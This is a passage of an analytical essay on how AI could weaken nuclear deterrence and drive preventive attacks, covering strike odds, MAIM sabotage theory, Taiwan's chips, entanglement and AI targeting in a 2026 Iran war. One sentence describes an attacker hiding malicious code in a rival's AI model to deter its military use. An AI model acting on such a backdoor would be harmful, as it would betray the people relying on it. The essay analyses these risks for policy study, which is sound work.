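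A country that lost confidence in its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, and points out that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025. A perfect missile shield might therefore lead countries to adopt more dangerous ways of delivering a bomb.

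### The odds that nothing survives

Suppose a state has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. These odds are far better than anyone is known to have. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the attacker has about a 22% chance of destroying everything (0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker would destroy about 98.6% of the targets on average and still face retaliation almost four times out of five. To have a 90% chance of destroying everything, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each target.

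The calculation changes a great deal if the attacks tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a single AI program directing the whole search for submarines might find all ten, or none if the defender had deceived it. Each submarine would still face a 95% chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all ten would rise from 60% to 95%. If the attacks on the launchers were linked in the same way, the chance that nothing survived would be about 94%.

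Linked attacks would give the attacker these better odds, but a failure would be much worse. All ten submarines would survive about once in 10 trillion attempts if the attacks were independent, but one time in 20 if they were linked. They could then fire hundreds of warheads.

The attacker's failures might also be spread out if following one submarine meant taking sensors away from another. The attacker could then usually destroy most of the force but would rarely destroy all of it. In the extreme case, with the same odds of destroying each target, at least one would always survive.

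No attacker could know these odds in advance. Fearon stresses that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy. If leaders think there is a 20% chance that an undiscovered flaw in the plan would let a weapon escape, they cannot put their chance of complete success above 80%, however good each separate figure looks. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a claim that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

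Missile defence would give an attacker only limited protection against retaliation. If one submarine survived with 90 warheads and the defence had a 95% chance of stopping each, it would have about a 1% chance of stopping all 90, and four or five would get through on average.

Whether four or five explosions would be enough to deter an attack is a political question. Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academics think that destroying even 90% of an enemy's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, the ability to destroy enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm from a nuclear war. Their reasoning is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. For a government that thinks this way, AI could make an attack more tempting even if it didn't make a perfect strike possible.

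Fearon still considers a planned attack in peacetime unlikely, because few political gains would be worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike. A leader who expects to be attacked anyway might think it safer to strike first and face retaliation from a few surviving weapons than to wait for a full attack.

### Whether an attacker could outpace its rival

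Pimpale and his critics agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Pimpale accepts that today's forces can survive an attack and that countermeasures exist. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that fast enough AI progress could create dangerous periods of vulnerability. They disagree mainly about whether one side could gain a lead and deploy new weapons faster than the other could adapt.

A defender is vulnerable for a time if it takes longer to notice the threat and respond than the attacker takes to build its new forces. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to build them. A rival that noticed after one year and needed two more to respond would be vulnerable for a year if the forces took two years to build, and not at all if they took five. New submarines can take a decade to build, but netting, decoys and more frequent patrols take much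 less time.

The attacker's speed depends on how much AI could cut costs, and Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold cut is incomplete. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production to get roughly 70 to 80% cheaper. Pimpale argues that this is possible because development and testing account for much of the price of parts. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

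Fearon thinks such plans also underestimate how long it takes to put an invention into use. Even if AI designed an excellent weapon, people would still have to build factories, settle disputes between organisations and train crews. Pimpale replies that stronger AI would let the attacker answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce a new one. That may be true of software and design, but the defender often needs only old technology, and it has to save only a few weapons.

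The defender also has to notice that something has changed. A country could hardly hide thousands of new satellites or ocean sensors, although Pimpale suggests it might disguise weapons in orbit as a data centre. Winter-Levy is more concerned that a state could suddenly get better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, because a rival might never notice. But better analysis software could use only existing sensors, which don't cover large parts of the ocean.

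Goldstein and Salib leave open whether AGI would defeat deterrence. They warn against both underestimating how much AI could change and assuming it could do anything. They see serious danger even if nuclear weapons remain safe, because a threatened government may take great risks to protect them.

A defender with a large and varied arsenal seems to have the advantage if it responds in time. That advantage is less certain for states with small arsenals. North Korea, for example, has no missile submarine force like those of the larger powers, so an attacker would mainly have to find a few dozen missiles in a small country. Very fast progress in AI, which nobody can rule out, would make the advantage less certain for larger powers too.

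### How fear alone could raise the risk

A state's leaders can be wrong about whether its weapons would survive an attack. If the weapons are vulnerable and only a rival knows it, the main danger is that the rival will attack. If the weapons are safe but the leaders don't believe it, the danger comes from what they do to protect themselves. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are wrong.

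Governments feared losing their ability to retaliate long before the current advances in AI. Acton (2018) wrote that China and Russia increasingly worried that the United States could attack their nuclear forces with conventional weapons and then intercept any missiles that survived. Fearon thinks Russia's concern about American missile defence contributed to its decision to develop Poseidon, even though those defences could not have stopped a large Russian attack.

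Each of the main ways to protect a nuclear force creates a danger of its own.

| Reaction | What it protects against | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Loss of silo missiles | Launching because of a false alarm |
| Sending more launchers and submarines out on patrol | A surprise attack on bases | More accidents, and a rival that suspects an attack is coming |
| Giving officers or machines authority to launch | Loss of leaders or communications | Launching by mistake or without permission |
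| Building more warheads and new kinds of weapons | Heavy losses and missile defences | A rival that builds more weapons in response |

Launch on warning is the quickest of these to adopt, because a state with warning sensors and ready missiles may only have to change its orders. If a warning system gave one serious false alarm every ten years, and fear of a disarming strike raised the chance that leaders would launch in response from 1% to 5%, the average time between mistaken launches would fall from 1,000 years to 200. The risk would rise this much even if the rival had no new weapon.

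Sending weapons out on patrol protects them without requiring a faster decision, but it also creates risks. Winter-Levy notes that launchers driven faster to avoid detection are more likely to have accidents, and that crews who communicate less to stay hidden are harder to control. A rival that sees launchers leaving their bases may also put its own forces on alert.

Leaders who fear for their survival may give launch authority to others. Goldstein and Salib suggest that an American government worried about assassination by AI-guided drones could pass the authority down the chain of command. They also imagine systems that would launch automatically unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals. With such a system, a broken communications link could start a nuclear war. Horowitz (2026) tentatively concludes that the less confident states are that they can retaliate, the more likely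 they are to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

Building more weapons protects a state's ability to retaliate well enough that frightened governments will probably do it. In the earlier example, 100 extra launchers would cut the attacker's chance of destroying every launcher from 22% to 8%. But some of the new missiles could also threaten the rival's silos, giving the rival reason to be afraid too. China's recent build-up fits this pattern, though its leaders may have other motives and there is no public evidence that fear of AI caused it.

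Pimpale expects governments to build more warheads and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe AI might weaken their deterrent. They might also try to sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects. These reactions could begin years before anyone builds the weapons that leaders fear.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which no government knows what its rivals' AI can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Openness could reduce false fears, but a faster race would leave threatened states less time to protect their weapons. A government that found a way to locate enemy submarines would also have good reason to keep it secret, because the enemy could start working on countermeasures as soon as it found out.

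## Attacking a rival to stop its AI lead

A government that expects a rival's AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless can try to protect those weapons or stop the AI. Attacking a nuclear-armed country to slow its AI research would be extremely risky. Analysts still take the possibility seriously because states have gone to war over expected shifts in power before, and the country attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

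### What counts as a preventive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. Bombing a rival's data centres to keep it from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work) would be preventive. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a merely preventive war is usually illegal, though a preemptive one may be legal.

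A government could use sabotage or coercive threats to prevent a rival from gaining an AI lead. Sabotage damages the rival's project by limited and often deniable means, such as planting malware in a data centre or cutting its power supply. In a coercive threat, the government demands that the rival stop and threatens to harm it otherwise, which works best if the threat never has to be carried out. Mueller counts both as preventive attack, a broader category than preventive war as it is usually defined. The choice of method affects the nuclear risk, because a government is much less likely to use nuclear weapons in response to malware than in response to a missile strike on its territory.

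### The case for attacking

The argument that AI could lead to a preventive attack has four premises:

1. A lead in AI could give one state lasting dominance over the others.
2. A rival government believes this.
3. The rival cannot trust the leading state's promises not to abuse its power.
4. The rival has a way to stop or delay the leading state at an acceptable cost.

Such dominance is often called a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the term for a position from which one actor could take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. The usual explanation is that a state could reach this position through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and a small lead grows quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,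 who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive because AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

Nuclear deterrence is the main reason to doubt this premise. Goldstein and Salib argue that if deterrence survives, the loser of the AI race might lose proxy wars and most of its influence abroad, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. Those losses would be serious, but they would hardly justify a nuclear war.

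The evidence about what Chinese leaders believe is mixed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney says influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Mueller suggests Beijing might be content to let American companies lead, and then to copy what they produce and put it to better use. However, in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the private company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Chinese officials could therefore see American companies' lead as a threat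 from the American government.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises of restraint are hard to believe. First, states usually keep promises partly to protect their reputations, but a state that dominated all others would no longer need their trust. Second, even a sincere promise might not reassure a rival, because new leaders may have different intentions and current ones may want more once they can get it.

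### Fearon's commitment problem

James Fearon explained in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, why a shift in power can cause war even when both sides know all the facts. War is destructive, so two governments should normally prefer a settlement that gives each what it could expect from fighting. But a state growing stronger can't bind itself to honour today's settlement once it has the power to demand a better one.

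Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, of which 0.1 comes from having it today and 0.9 from having it later. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.1 chance later. The winner keeps everything from then on, and the declining state loses c by fighting. Attacking today is worth 0.6 − c on average to the declining state.

To prevent the attack, the rising state could give up everything today, which is worth 0.1. Later, it would need to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, or 0.1 − c. If c is 0.1 or more, this is nothing, and the declining state can't be pushed below zero. Waiting is therefore worth 0.1, and attacking pays if 0.6 − c is greater than 0.1, so war must cost less than 0.5. (If c is below 0.1, the later offer is slightly above zero, but attacking still pays.)

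Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 0.6 of the stake today and later. The declining state would get 0.6 without the losses of a war, and the rising state would keep 0.4, more than it could expect from fighting today. The deal fails because the rising state would have no reason to honour it once its chance of winning had risen to 0.9.

Doubt about the power shift weakens the case for war. Patell and Guest note that a rival may be unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether an American government would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a leader put the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the previous ones were true, the chance of all three would be 10%. Suppose that without the shift the declining state could still get 0.6 − c later. With a 20% chance of the shift, attacking would be worthwhile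 only if the cost of war were below about 0.24. With a 10% chance, the cost would have to be below 0.05.

The example also overstates the benefit of attacking because it assumes that victory settles the dispute for good. An attack on data centres might only delay the rival's project, and the rival would probably rebuild with more determination and less trust.

### Why nuclear retaliation usually defeats the case

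Suppose the loss from a nuclear war would be ten times the value of the disputed stake, and q is the chance that the victim retaliates with nuclear weapons. The expected loss is 10q times the value of the stake, so even if the power shift were certain, attacking would be worthwhile only if q were below 5%. If the shift had a 20% chance of happening, q would have to be below about 2.4%. These limits leave out the conventional retaliation, sanctions and loss of trade that the attack might also bring.

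A declining state that can still retaliate also has less to fear from waiting. Some beliefs could still make an attack seem worthwhile.

| What leaders would have to believe | How it favours an attack | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The victim will not answer a limited or deniable attack with nuclear weapons | Retaliation looks less likely | An attack small enough to hide may achieve little |
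| Losing the AI race would be as bad as a nuclear war | A greater risk of retaliation looks acceptable | A state that can still retaliate has a good chance of surviving |
| The rival's AI will soon make their own nuclear weapons useless | Waiting looks much worse | A disarming strike would be extremely difficult |
| War with the rival is coming anyway | Peace no longer seems available | Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major wars with each other |

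The result changes most if the attacker believes a nuclear war would be only as bad as losing the race, rather than ten times as bad. It can then accept a retaliation risk of up to 50%. Patell and Guest think a government that feared for its country's survival might consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking.

The most plausible belief is that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear retaliation. Mueller thinks there is certainly some level of attack below which a nuclear response is very unlikely, but nobody can be sure in advance what that level is. Lesser punishments may not deter a state that is losing the race. If China destroyed American data centres and the United States destroyed Chinese ones in return, China might accept the trade, because it would have removed the greater threat. To deter such an attack, the United States would have to threaten more than an equal response,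 and that threat is harder to believe after a minor act of sabotage.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, build a theory of deterrence on this kind of sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage the project of any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying.

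Delaney explains that they make two claims, which people often confuse. One is that great powers are already in this situation, and the other is that governments should make it more stable because it is the safest available path. He restates the first claim as a chain of events and gives his own probability for each:

| Event | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
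| If so, China acts and delays American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives Delaney's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), the outcome most likely to lead to war. His estimates are personal judgements.

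His list of possible attacks escalates from cyberattacks on data centres to covert sabotage, the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes. The most extreme are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would damage electronics across much of the country.

MAIM depends on each side being able to detect a bid for dominance in time. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney is more optimistic, because he expects American AI companies to remain vulnerable to Chinese spies and thinks an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years. But spies could miss a sudden algorithmic breakthrough, or learn exactly what a company had built without knowing what it would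 lead to.

Delaney says that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could argue against giving AI laboratories the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can detect what is happening there and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals, or a less cautious government, to steal the AI.

Critics also ask what would trigger sabotage. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the leading state could keep adding computing power in steps too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a clear limit. NATO has never specified exactly what would lead it to shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is still cautious. He adds that China could show how worried it was by starting with minor sabotage and escalating slowly. This would leave time to negotiate, but each act could provoke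 retaliation from a government that did not understand the warning.

It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Mazarr argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to damage. An attacker might also hide malicious code in a model, or claim to have done so, to make its owners afraid to use it for military purposes. But the leading state could move its computers underground or spread training across many sites, which would force the attacker to do more damage to cause the same delay.

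*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) warns that a government racing to lead in AI would make its national project more vulnerable to a single military strike if it put the project in one place for secrecy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, which would also reduce the reward for attacking it. But if minor sabotage stopped working, a rival that still feared the American lead would have to accept it or try something more destructive.

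MAIM is most convincing as a prediction of cyberattacks and espionage, which great powers already use against each other. It is much less convincing as a way to keep the peace for years, because sabotage that is safe to attempt may not stop a determined great power, and an attack large enough to stop one would look like the start of a war.

### How likely analysts think an attack is

The most systematic assessment is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). The two RAND researchers concluded from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

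The analysis has four variables, quoted in the AI newsletter Import AI: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well each method of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using it, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect this to happen quickly and to permanently favour the first country to develop AGI.

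The finding about monopolies makes sense because a state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. The state with AGI might also have better weapons and cyber tools. The attacker could therefore be the United States as easily as China. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia can't compete in AI.

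Import AI points out that advisers who persuade government leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may encourage safety rules, but may also convince those leaders that they can't let a rival have it.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give several reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war over AI. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

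These conclusions are compatible with RAND's. The risk is low now partly because few leaders hold the beliefs necessary for such an attack, but an event such as a sudden military demonstration could lead more leaders to adopt them faster than governments could agree on how to respond.

Simulations provide little evidence either way. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that opened with news that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. The participants focused on improving the government's understanding of AI at home and abroad. Both games have the same weaknesses as the simulated crises with language models, because the players had nothing at stake and the designers chose the scenarios.

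### How governments decided in the past

American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme for several years before its first test. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack might miss some facilities. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack, and China tested one on 16 October.

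This case counts against expecting preventive war, because the United States held back even though China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Poor intelligence added to the uncertainty. In August 1964 American analysts judged that China would probably not test a weapon before the end of the year, and they expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. An attacker would have at least as much trouble judging an AI project, whose most important advances may be in software. In 1969, when China had a few nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union also considered attacking its nuclear sites and held back.

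The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that a government will risk nuclear war to reverse a shift in power. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's military chiefs recommended air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even. The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

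Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as a precedent, but it differs in important ways. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, could demand that the Soviets remove them and could watch them leave. A government that demanded an end to a rival's AI research would find it much harder to specify what had to stop, or to check that it had. The crisis also involved more than the military balance. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued at the time that the missiles did not change that balance much, but Kennedy had warned publicly that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba.

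Iran shows how a campaign of sabotage can turn into open war. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 machines for enriching uranium around 2010. Assassins later killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and military leaders, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at only months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. After the attacks, inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. American forces were again at war with Iran eight months after the bombing.

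The campaign shows that governments will use the whole range of preventive methods, and will repeat them when the delay they gained runs out. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from building more weapons. In these cases, governments attacked when they could bear the likely retaliation, but went no further than threats, a blockade or a bargain against nuclear powers.

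### How Taiwan's chips could feed a crisis

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in TSMC's factories. American AI companies depend on these chips, and China claims the island as its territory. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI could therefore blockade Taiwan instead of attacking the United States. If the number of AI chips in American data centres doubled every year, a one-year halt in deliveries would leave the country with half as many as it would otherwise have had. Existing chips would keep working, so a blockade would slow a leading AI project without shutting it down.

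Some people argue that the factories protect Taiwan, an idea often called the "silicon shield". Chinese industry depends on Taiwanese chips, and a war could wreck the factories. Even undamaged factories would soon stop producing without foreign equipment, materials and skilled staff. The United States also has more reason to defend Taiwan because the island supplies its most important technology. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in 2021 that Taiwan could strengthen this protection by threatening to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded.

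The opposing argument is that China would lose less if the factories closed, because American export controls have restricted its access to the best AI chips since October 2022. In a race, China might even gain from a halt that hurt the United States more, since it would slow the American lead. McKinney and Harris's threat to destroy the factories would then deter China less. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has loosened some controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Such sales may speed up Chinese AI, but they also give China more to lose from a war.

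A blockade would do great damage to American AI while there are few new factories in the United States, but the damage will shrink as more of them open. A Chinese leader who wanted to use this leverage would therefore have a reason to act sooner, as in Fearon's example. The factories would also make the United States less dependent on Taiwan and perhaps less willing to fight for it, which gives China a reason to wait. Nobody can say with confidence which effect is stronger.

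Chips are unlikely to be the main cause of a war over Taiwan, since China's claim is decades older than the AI industry and rests on nationalism and the island's location. But they could make a crisis harder to settle. If China blockaded Taiwan to put political pressure on it, American leaders might think the aim was to cripple American AI and respond more forcefully than Beijing expected.

A war over Taiwan could also remove some of the restraint that now protects AI projects. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry during such a war to weaken its economy and armed forces, even if AI had not caused the fighting. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once it was at war with China.

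## Escalation from conventional and cyber conflict

A war over Taiwan could become nuclear even if neither side wanted it to or attacked the other's AI industry. Each side would try to disable the satellites, radars and networks that guide the enemy's conventional weapons, and some of this equipment also serves nuclear forces. Nuclear and conventional forces can also share bases or missiles. Analysts call this overlap entanglement, and it can make an attack on one force look like an attack on the other.

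### What nuclear and conventional forces share

American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also help missile defences find conventional ones. Russia's ground radars warn of nuclear attack and track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) gives these examples and adds that China's air-defence radars protect both its nuclear and conventional forces. Russia's Iskander launcher and China's DF-26 missile can use either nuclear or conventional warheads, and an enemy may not know which kind is coming until it explodes.

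Acton thinks entanglement is becoming more dangerous because cyberweapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles increasingly threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment. Digital systems have given hackers new ways in, and funding cuts have left the American command system with fewer backups. An enemy might disable NC3 on purpose as part of a disarming strike, or damage it while trying to win a conventional battle, which Acton calls an incidental attack.

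### A war over Taiwan, step by step

Suppose China and the United States are fighting over Taiwan, and China is firing conventional missiles at American bases in Japan and Guam. Early-warning satellites help American defences shoot many of them down, so Chinese commanders order a cyberattack on the network that carries the satellites' data. They may consider this a modest step. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* explains that attacks on command systems are tempting early in a crisis if they are reversible or limited to one region. Such attacks give a military advantage and show a willingness to take risks, but the public may never learn of them.

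| Action | Purpose | How the other side might interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| China disrupts the satellite network | To get more conventional missiles past American defences | Preparation for a nuclear strike |
| The United States bombs anti-satellite weapons and radars inside China | To protect its remaining satellites | The start of an attack on China's nuclear forces |
| China moves its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases | To keep them safe | Preparation to launch |
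| The United States searches for those missiles and puts its bombers on alert | To be ready for a nuclear attack | Preparation for a disarming strike |

The Chinese cyberattack could also frighten American leaders even if they did not expect a nuclear strike. The American strategy of damage limitation depends on satellites that can find mobile missiles and guide defences. If those satellites were failing, leaders might fear that the strategy would soon be impossible. Acton calls this the closing of the "damage-limitation window".

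Acton considers nuclear threats or conventional strikes deep inside enemy territory more likely than nuclear use as a result of each of these steps. But in its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States explicitly threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on NC3, and each lesser response would give the other side a new reason for fear.

The first cyberattack would look less alarming if American officials could easily see a conventional reason for it. Suppose they put the chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike at 1%. They expect China to disrupt the satellites 80% of the time before such a strike and 20% of the time in a purely conventional war. The disruption would then raise their estimate to only about 4%. If the satellites had no conventional use, China might disrupt them only 2% of the time in a conventional war, and an attack on them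 would raise the estimate to about 29%. Giving nuclear forces their own satellites would therefore make attacks on those satellites rarer but much more frightening. Acton also sees trade-offs in every alternative to shared satellites.

AI could make the first step easier by helping to find weaknesses in the network. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* gives a similar example, in which an AI-assisted cyberattack on a shared space system leads the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

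### How AI shortens decision time

Software that finds targets quickly lets an attacker destroy more before the victim's leaders understand what is happening. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, the United States used its Maven targeting system to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon project that produced it, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. A nuclear-armed country under such an attack could lose hundreds of radars and command posts in a day. Its leaders might have to decide whether their nuclear weapons would be attacked next before they knew which losses were incidental.

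Autonomous weapons can also act faster than people can follow. Armed forces want them partly because they keep working when jamming cuts them off from their operators, but commanders can't recall them while they are cut off. If two such systems met, they could exchange fire for several minutes before an officer on either side had read the first report. According to AI Frontiers, the outcome of such encounters is unpredictable because governments hide what their military AI can do and the first real test will probably come in a crisis.

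Drones have already struck nuclear forces. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit an early-warning radar as well as Russia's bomber bases. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, includes drone strikes among the air attacks that could lead the country to use nuclear weapons.

### Whether manoeuvring weapons leave only minutes

AI Frontiers also claims that hypersonic glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. A rocket accelerates the glider, which then flies through the upper atmosphere and can turn to avoid sensors and defences. AI can help steer the glider. The essay gives no evidence for its figure, which depends on the sensors, flight path and distance.

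Satellites should detect the launch of a glider about as early as any other launch, because its rocket is just as hot. Over long distances, the glider is also no faster than a ballistic missile. The physicists Cameron Tracy and David Wright calculated in 2020 that a glider would take longer to reach its target than a ballistic missile on a low trajectory, and that existing satellites could detect it for most of its flight. So the first warning of an attack from another continent would still come almost half an hour before impact.

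The claim is more accurate for ground radars. Because the Earth is curved, a radar can detect an object at height h from up to about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. That is about 3,600 km for a ballistic missile 1,000 km up, but only about 800 km for a glider at 50 km. At 5 km per second, the glider would cover that distance in less than three minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland or Britain might detect it sooner, unless it flew around them.

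American forces require two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before they retaliate, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. A glider might delay radar confirmation until the last few minutes. The president would then have to decide on satellite data alone or wait until it was almost too late to launch the silo missiles. The United States is adding low-orbit satellites to track gliders. These satellites could provide more data, but not the independent check that radar gives.

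Distance affects warning time more than manoeuvring does. A glider launched from 2,000 km away might arrive in about ten minutes, and so could a submarine's ballistic missile on a low trajectory. Chinese missiles fired at Taiwan or southern Japan would leave less than ten minutes' warning whether or not they could manoeuvre.

### SIPRI's analysis of AI outside nuclear weapons

In a June 2025 SIPRI analysis, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer focus on two uses of AI in conventional forces: decision-support systems, and autonomous weapons that could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. They argue that the main danger from decision support is that it will leave people less able to judge what they are told, rather than remove them from decisions. Even when a tool only displays information, its layout and wording can push leaders towards a more alarming interpretation.

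SIPRI adds that software is much better at predicting physical events, such as where a missile will land, than at predicting an enemy leader's intentions. In the Taiwan example, AI might quickly establish which satellites had failed and how, but American leaders would most need to know why China had attacked the satellites.

According to SIPRI, the danger also depends on a country's nuclear posture. Mistakes are hardest to correct in Russia and the United States because they keep nuclear forces on high alert. SIPRI considered China safer because it stored warheads apart from missiles, though China may now be abandoning this practice. SIPRI also suggested that a Chinese launch may need approval from a group of leaders, which could help catch errors. According to AI Frontiers, however, the chairman has sole authority to order a launch.

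Chernavskikh and Palayer describe their work as a first step and do not estimate how much AI raises the risk. They also cite the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues as showing that language models chose more escalatory options than human participants, but that study had no human participants. Their argument about autonomous weapons is more careful, and it supports the view that small arsenals are the most vulnerable.

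### What the 2026 Iran war shows

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combined data from radars, satellites, drones and intercepted communications, and helped choose targets and weapons. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the scale and pace of the strikes were apparently new, though AI targeting was not.

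The target list is the war's most relevant evidence about nuclear risk. It included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets, together more than a quarter of the total. In China or Russia, some command-and-control and air-defence sites also serve nuclear forces. If 5% did, the same campaign would hit about 175 of these shared sites in 38 days, or four to five a day.

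Officers were supposed to review every target, but the Pentagon has not said how long they had. A single team checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams splitting the list would have had almost half an hour. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that the time for review was "exceedingly small" (O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Both claims are hard to check because the Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment on its performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

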